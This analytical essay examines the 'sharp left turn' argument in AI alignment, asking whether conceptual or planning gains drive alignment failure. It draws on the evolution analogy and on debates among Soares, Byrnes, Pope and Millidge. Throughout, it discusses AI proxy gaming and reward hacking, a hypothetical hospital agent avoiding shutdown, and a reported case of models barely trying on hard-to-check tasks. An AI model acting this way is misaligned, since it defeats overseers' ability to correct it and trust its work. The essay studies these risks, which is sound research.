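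*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the company Goodfire AI, illustrates this with two models. The first has learned a false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. When it uses the rule to work out how a suspension bridge behaves in a storm, the results don't fit, and it can find the mistake without help. The second model's trainers wanted it to value niceness, but it also learned to value making people dependent on it. It may notice this, but whether it tries to change depends on what it already values, and there is no test like the bridge calculation to show that the value is wrong.

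The essay adds that trainers may select the wrong values from the start, for example by rewarding agreeableness more than sincerity. So "alignment fails to generalise" can describe a system that lost its good values or one that only appeared to have them. Soares seems to mainly mean the second case, since he expects the transition to reveal that alignment was always shallow.

A review on the Alignment Forum stresses that the sharp left turn is a claim about a mechanism, not just an observation that capabilities have so far generalised better than alignment. That makes it hard to test on existing systems. Soares says in advance that a language model's good answers to moral questions are weak evidence either way. He notes that chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this wouldn't make an enhanced chimp any more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of its genes.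 He says he might change his mind if AI systems passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't name the thresholds, so it is unclear whether the mathematical results of 2026 would count.

### Reading each step twice

Each step could be about new concepts or about better planning.

| Step | If the gain is conceptual | If the gain is in planning |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities generalise far | The system forms concepts that fit fields it never trained in | The same search works in any field the system can already model |
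| They have a common core | Reality corrects bad predictions, so learners come to predict alike | Looking ahead and keeping options open help with almost any goal |
| The objective is free | An old goal can extend to new categories in several ways | A better search serves whatever score it receives |
| Alignment fails | The goal attaches to the wrong categories, or to none | The goal stays the same, and the search finds harmful plans that score well |

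The planning reading has trouble explaining the first step, because better search can at most find the best policy that the existing concepts allow. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, which evolution never selected them to do. Nobody could have reached either field by searching harder through plans built from a hunter-gatherer's concepts. But a language model has already been trained on what humans have written about fields like astrophysics, so better planning could take it a long way into bioengineering before it needed concepts that humans don't have.

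The planning reading is stronger for the second step. Checking one's work, looking ahead and staying switched on help with most goals, so many kinds of training should encourage them. Training also pushes a system towards accurate predictions, but very different categories can predict equally well within the range of the training data. For example, the network described earlier predicted orbits without Newton's force.

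Two claims in Yudkowsky's list need to be reconciled. He writes that questions about what the environment is like, and about which outputs affect it, have something like a single bucket of answers. He also writes that an AI's thoughts aren't built from human concepts and are probably "utterly alien". Both can be true if those answers are predictions that an AI could make using different sets of categories. But then an AI's ontology can vary as well as its objective. Training might settle on any of several ontologies, including some with no category for what people care about.

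Kumar (2022) comes closest to separating the two readings, in *Will Capabilities Generalise More?*, which collects arguments on both sides. One argument is that general cognitive abilities follow simple laws and alignment doesn't. Another is that the world follows simple laws and human values don't. Kumar notes that these are similar, except that the first concerns cognitive abilities and the second concerns knowledge. Kumar doesn't ask whether gains in cognitive abilities would damage values differently from gains in knowledge.

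The third step holds on both readings. A planner takes its score as given, and when an agent's ontology changes, its old goal may not determine the new one. For example, the agent in de Blanc's corridor could not tell whether its designers cared about the socket or the distance to the door.

The fourth step needs assumptions that neither text supplies. If the jump is conceptual and the new concepts only refine the old ones, alignment need not fail, because every old score still applies. The argument requires new concepts that cut across the old ones, or a network that loses access to its old features. If the jump is in planning, the argument requires a flaw in the old goal that the new search can find, and the experiments on reward hacking make this easy to believe. A reader might therefore accept the first step by thinking of physics and the fourth by thinking of reward hacking, without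 noticing that the two examples involve different kinds of capability gain.

### What evolution did to human drives

Both texts rely heavily on one historical case, human evolution. Natural selection favoured humans with high *inclusive genetic fitness*, meaning they were good at passing on their genes, including the copies that relatives carry. Humans evolved drives, such as hunger and the enjoyment of sex, that served this fitness in the ancestral environment. When people became much more capable, they kept those drives but invented condoms, which let them enjoy sex without passing on their genes.

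Contraception mostly fits the planning reading. People have a drive for sex, whether or not a child follows. Learning how pregnancy happens let them distinguish sex that could lead to a child from sex that couldn't, but this refinement left the drive intact because it applied equally to both. Fitness suffered when people looked for ways to have sex without having children and found good ones, much as the hospital agent, by searching longer, found a way to have few high readings without healthy patients. New concepts also played a part, since nobody could have developed the contraceptive pill without concepts such as hormones.

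Humans developed the concept of genetic fitness long after drives such as hunger had evolved. Soares points out that apes couldn't eat or mate for the sake of fitness because they couldn't reason about it. Humans can, but they still eat because they are hungry. Byrnes (2025) remarks in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, that if people explicitly wanted fitness, they would bid their life savings to become sperm donors. Learning about fitness didn't redirect the drives toward it, and it didn't disrupt them either, because food and pain remained valid categories. People who learn about fitness are like the hospital agent that learns about infection and keeps lowering every fever.

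Neither example shows a new concept disrupting an old value. Byrnes comes closer with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs humans to have high genetic fitness, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and comes back today. Ev finds people who care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky, which would have been hard to predict from their drives alone. One day Ev may also find that people have replaced their DNA with an artificial molecule that resists cancer. Byrnes thinks this could be a triumph or a disaster for Ev, who might have wanted copies of DNA in particular or of any genetic material, and would have designed the same humans either way. In this story the designer's goal splinters, while the humans' drives work as they always did.

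Byrnes points out that people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains as their ancestors of 100,000 years ago. Most of that gain must have come from accumulated ideas and the options they opened up, although writing and larger groups surely also helped people plan. If so, the gain was largely conceptual, while the best-known failure, contraception, came mainly from planning. The human case therefore gives more support to an argument that needs both new concepts and better planning than to an argument that needs only one of them.

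Yudkowsky notes that farming didn't break the link between human drives and fitness. Contraception came much later, in a burst of technology that was very fast by evolutionary standards. By then people had also begun to reflect on themselves more and to take more of their behaviour from culture. Many of the conditions that had kept the drives in line with fitness failed at about the same time. This timing is a good reason to expect several problems at once after a fast gain in capability, but it doesn't separate the effects of new technology from those of new self-understanding.

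Byrnes summarises Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace as denying that alignment failed at all, because humans haven't gone extinct, most people still want children, and their descendants may one day settle the universe. Contraception has arguably weakened the link between drives and fitness without destroying it. How worrying that is depends on how much more technological change is to come, and Byrnes doesn't think it is anywhere near its end.

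### Pope's objection to the analogy

Quintin Pope, one of the critics Byrnes answers, accepts that humans took a sharp turn but thinks it happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. A human brain that makes two small adjustments per second makes more than a billion in 20 years. For most of evolutionary history, what an animal learned died with it, and a generation of natural selection made only one slight change to the genes. Then culture allowed people to pass some of what they learned to their children. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

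AI developers don't throw away their systems' learning in this way. They put most of their computing power into training one large network and keep the result. Pope concludes that AI has no comparable reserve to draw on. He still thinks AI could advance quickly by helping with AI research or gathering its own training data, but he expects those advances to be less abrupt and less general. He also expects most current alignment techniques to keep working through them with ordinary engineering work.

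If Pope is right, the human case is poor evidence for a sudden jump. His objection applies mostly to the conceptual reading, because culture accumulates knowledge. It is weaker against planning gains, which may need no new data. Braun's chess program, for example, gained almost 1,600 points from search alone, with every weight frozen. The objection also doesn't affect the third step, since an objective could be a free parameter whether capabilities grow quickly or slowly.

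Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope has explained only part of the human advance, because people have to recognise which ideas are good and keep building on them, as well as pass them on. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without any new data. Byrnes calls the ability they rely on "discernment", a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else.

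In 2025, Byrnes wrote that AI systems could improve themselves in this way only where something external judged their work perfectly, such as a proof checker, and that they had not yet proved a long-standing conjecture on their own. AI has since proved several, including the Unique Games Conjecture, as Aaronson reported in October 2026. This removes the doubt about AI's ability in mathematics, but leaves open how well a system could keep improving in economics, law or moral philosophy, which have no proof checker.

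### Where the texts mix the two gains

Parts of *AGI Ruin* do treat concepts and planning separately. One item, about planning, says that a powerful AI will search parts of the option space that people don't. Another, about concepts, imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who couldn't tell from it why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics that nobody then knew. But the item that concludes that capabilities will generalise further than alignment groups the two together in a "single bucket". This is reasonable for explaining how training improves a system, since failed predictions and failed plans both bring corrections, but it is less helpful for explaining what happens to the system's values.

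Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divided the argument into claims and proposed ways in which a jump might occur. Several of these involve planning or concepts but not both:

- A system's input might teach it a faster way to think, so that it does a week's worth of reasoning with the computing power that used to give it a day's worth. This is a planning gain.
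- A system might acquire *situational awareness*, meaning that its world model comes to include the system itself and how its training works. This adds a category to its ontology.
- Developers might give a system a memory that grows over time. It could use the memory to keep track of longer plans or to store new concepts, so this could be either kind of gain.

Sharp left turn arguments also include a way that one gain might set off another. A system may improve steadily at many skills while lacking one that the rest depend on. When it acquires that skill, all the others become more useful. Situational awareness could have this effect on a good planner. The hospital agent is a small example, since it already planned far enough ahead to act on what it learned, that it was a program the doctors could switch off.

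The same researchers later described the jump as a rapid increase in capabilities such as planning and world modelling, without treating these separately. The discussion that followed shows how this can cause confusion. The researchers proposed finding a system with beneficial goals before the jump and relying on it to preserve them. A commenter objected that preserving the goals isn't the main difficulty. The system might keep its goals and still stop doing what people want, because doing what people want was never the best way to achieve them.

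That is the planning failure, and the hospital agent's constant orders are an example. The reply was that a system with the goal of being helpful would ask for feedback when its ontology shifted. Asking for feedback is a sensible precaution against the conceptual failure, but it wouldn't stop the constant orders, because an agent that prefers few high readings and still has a clear concept of a high reading has had no shift to ask about.

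Byrnes also runs the two together in warning that a system that keeps learning will repeatedly change its "ontology, ideas, and available options". New options don't always need a new ontology. Ice cream is a new way to satisfy an old taste for sugar, and Ev could have described it to the first humans as something cold and very sweet. To rule it out in advance, she would have had to think of it, but she wouldn't have needed new words, whereas a preference about Jupiter's position would have been harder to rule out.

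### Judging what nobody can yet describe

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Millidge, 2024) argues for the opposite prediction. Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. In language model training, the part that scores answers is often a small addition to a network that does everything else. A judge can also be cautious by treating any uncertain outcome as bad, but an agent that has to act under uncertainty can't rely on such a simple rule. If all this is right, a system's sense of what people want should extend well beyond what the system can do.

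Byrnes illustrates the point with a super-plague, which he doesn't know how to make but is firmly against. The example works because he already has the concept of a plague. Better planning makes more outcomes achievable without changing the terms that describe them, so people can often say in advance which ones they would hate. New concepts bring outcomes that people can't yet describe, and it is much less clear that these are easy to judge. The comparison with proofs also fails here, because checking a proof against a statement fixed beforehand doesn't establish whether a new definition is worth having.

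Suppose the doctors on a ward have never heard of infection and judge treatments only by how many fevers remain. One treatment leaves ten patients with a fever. Another uses a drug to lower temperatures and leaves only two with a fever, but the infections last longer. The doctors will choose the second. Millidge's rule about uncertain outcomes doesn't protect the patients, because it works only when the judge can tell that something is missing, and the outcome seems certain to these doctors.

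An AI that understood infection could explain it to them. People can learn concepts from machines, as Schut and colleagues' grandmasters probably did, although that experiment kept only concepts that had proved teachable. But in a discussion below the review, Byrnes points out that an AI explaining something has to decide what is relevant and which comparisons to use, and these choices depend on values. He suspects that nobody is really in control if the AI has all the understanding and the people have all the good judgement. Benson-Tilsen's dilemma about keeping new understanding separate comes from much the same problem.

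*Value generalisation theory of change* observes that nobody can define "human" or "suffering" for every possible future, but "prevent human suffering" still means something in ordinary cases, and people have some intuition about how to extend it to new ones. So Millidge's point probably weakens gradually as concepts become less familiar. It may hold well for a refinement that takes a sentence to explain, but poorly for a new field of science.

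It also has a limit on the planning side. Millidge concedes that a system optimising directly against a reward model could find flaws in it, especially if the system were much more capable than the model. A commenter on Kumar's list makes the same point about human judges. Even if they are right about most outcomes, a strong optimiser will seek out the cases where they are easy to fool. Judging the outcomes that a powerful search selects may therefore be much harder than judging typical ones.

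According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AI systems from around the time of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 seemed to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. This is one observer's impression of models that have since been replaced, and the behaviour may have several causes, but it is what one would expect if training can improve only what somebody can judge. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* adds that people could still understand what models at the time were doing by reviewing it directly. The good behaviour of those models therefore supports Millidge's claim for outcomes that people can describe, but is little evidence for it with other outcomes.

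### Values that improve with the world model

Millidge also argues that a system learns human values with almost no extra training while it learns to predict text, because people love to discuss them. Some critics of the sharp left turn go further and argue that conceptual gains should help alignment. They reason that any good utility function has to refer to concepts in the world model, so it can improve when those concepts improve.

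A commenter on Byrnes's review suggests why AI might do better than humans did. Evolution had to attach human drives to simple signals such as sweetness and pain, because genes have little room to specify anything more complex. Concepts apply to a wider range of situations than sensations do, so a goal stated in concepts should hold up better in new ones. Kumar's list includes a related argument, that alignment needs only a pointer to knowledge the system already has. For example, training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost millions of dollars, while teaching it to summarise cost only thousands.

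This is a strong reply to the view that new concepts must damage values. But it assumes that the goal already points to the right concept, whereas the hospital agent's goal points to temperature readings. The same difficulty came up in an exchange among alignment researchers. One suggested that a trading bot built to maximise money could be perfectly safe if it noticed that money was only a stand-in for satisfying people's preferences. Another answered that this leaves out a critical step, because the bot would still have to choose between the money and the preferences.

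A better world model makes it possible to state a better goal, but somebody has to find the right concept inside the network and connect the goal to it. At least one supporter of the view accepts that this step isn't automatic and calls it the core problem of alignment for neural networks. Soares would add that a system can understand human values very well and use that understanding only to predict what people will say.

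The reply that values will improve with the world model also doesn't help when only planning improves. If the AI's ontology stays fixed, a value defined in its terms gets no better, while the stronger search becomes more likely to find that value's flaws. The reply therefore depends on concepts improving along with planning, as well as on the goal pointing to the right concept.

### When both gains come together

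Defenders of the sharp left turn can reasonably answer that real jumps bring both gains at once. In Byrnes's account of open-ended learning, a new idea opens up new options, and pursuing those options leads to more new ideas. Yudkowsky expects higher intelligence to open up new options in the outside world and new ways of thinking inside the system. The same scientific culture produced both the contraceptive pill and the theory of genetic fitness. On a small scale, search in AlphaZero's training loop found better moves, and the network learned new features from them. If the gains always come together, it may seem pointless to ask which one the argument depends on.

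This answer addresses the argument's weakest points. Better planning alone doesn't easily explain how a system could go far beyond the concepts it started with, and new concepts alone may leave its old values intact. When a system gains both, the new concepts let it do more and the better planning lets it exploit flaws in its goal. Some failures, such as the hospital agent's avoidance of shutdown, require both gains, and an argument that combines them can be used to predict these failures as well as those that require only one.

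New concepts and better planning that arrive together over a century of human history, or over a whole training run, may still arrive separately from one test to the next. Developers can give a model more time to think without changing its weights, or improve a base model's predictions before any reinforcement learning. They could run at least a partial version of the swap test at such points. Krakovna and colleagues say the threat model doesn't require capabilities in different domains to generalise at the same time or in a sudden step. Byrnes expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, though he expects people to waste the time.

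How much this helps depends on how freely the system learns. If developers update it in stages and check it after each one, they have some chance of catching a change in its concepts before better planning lets the system act on it. If the system updates itself continuously while it works, new concepts and better planning may arrive together. Byrnes thinks people will eventually build such systems because they will be so useful, and points out that an AI chief executive would have to keep figuring out new things. The commercial pressure seems real, so the defenders' answer will probably get stronger as AI systems become more independent.

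The answer still doesn't establish that alignment will fail. New concepts can repair a planning failure as well as contribute to one, and a system that gains both could use its new understanding to work out what its designers meant. To rule this out, the defenders have to return to the third step and argue that nothing would motivate the system to do so, which neither kind of gain settles. Gaining both at once may be fairly safe if training has given the system a goal that refers to the right things, or a firm habit of asking when it is unsure, but if training has given it a proxy, people will have less time to discover the error.

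Byrnes mentions that developers could avoid having to predict the result by giving AI systems social and moral drives that resemble human ones, and then accepting whatever the systems come to value as they learn. People already do this with their children, whose future ideas they can't foresee either. He doesn't think current training methods produce such drives by default, and the plan would still depend on getting the drives right before the systems formed concepts their designers lacked.
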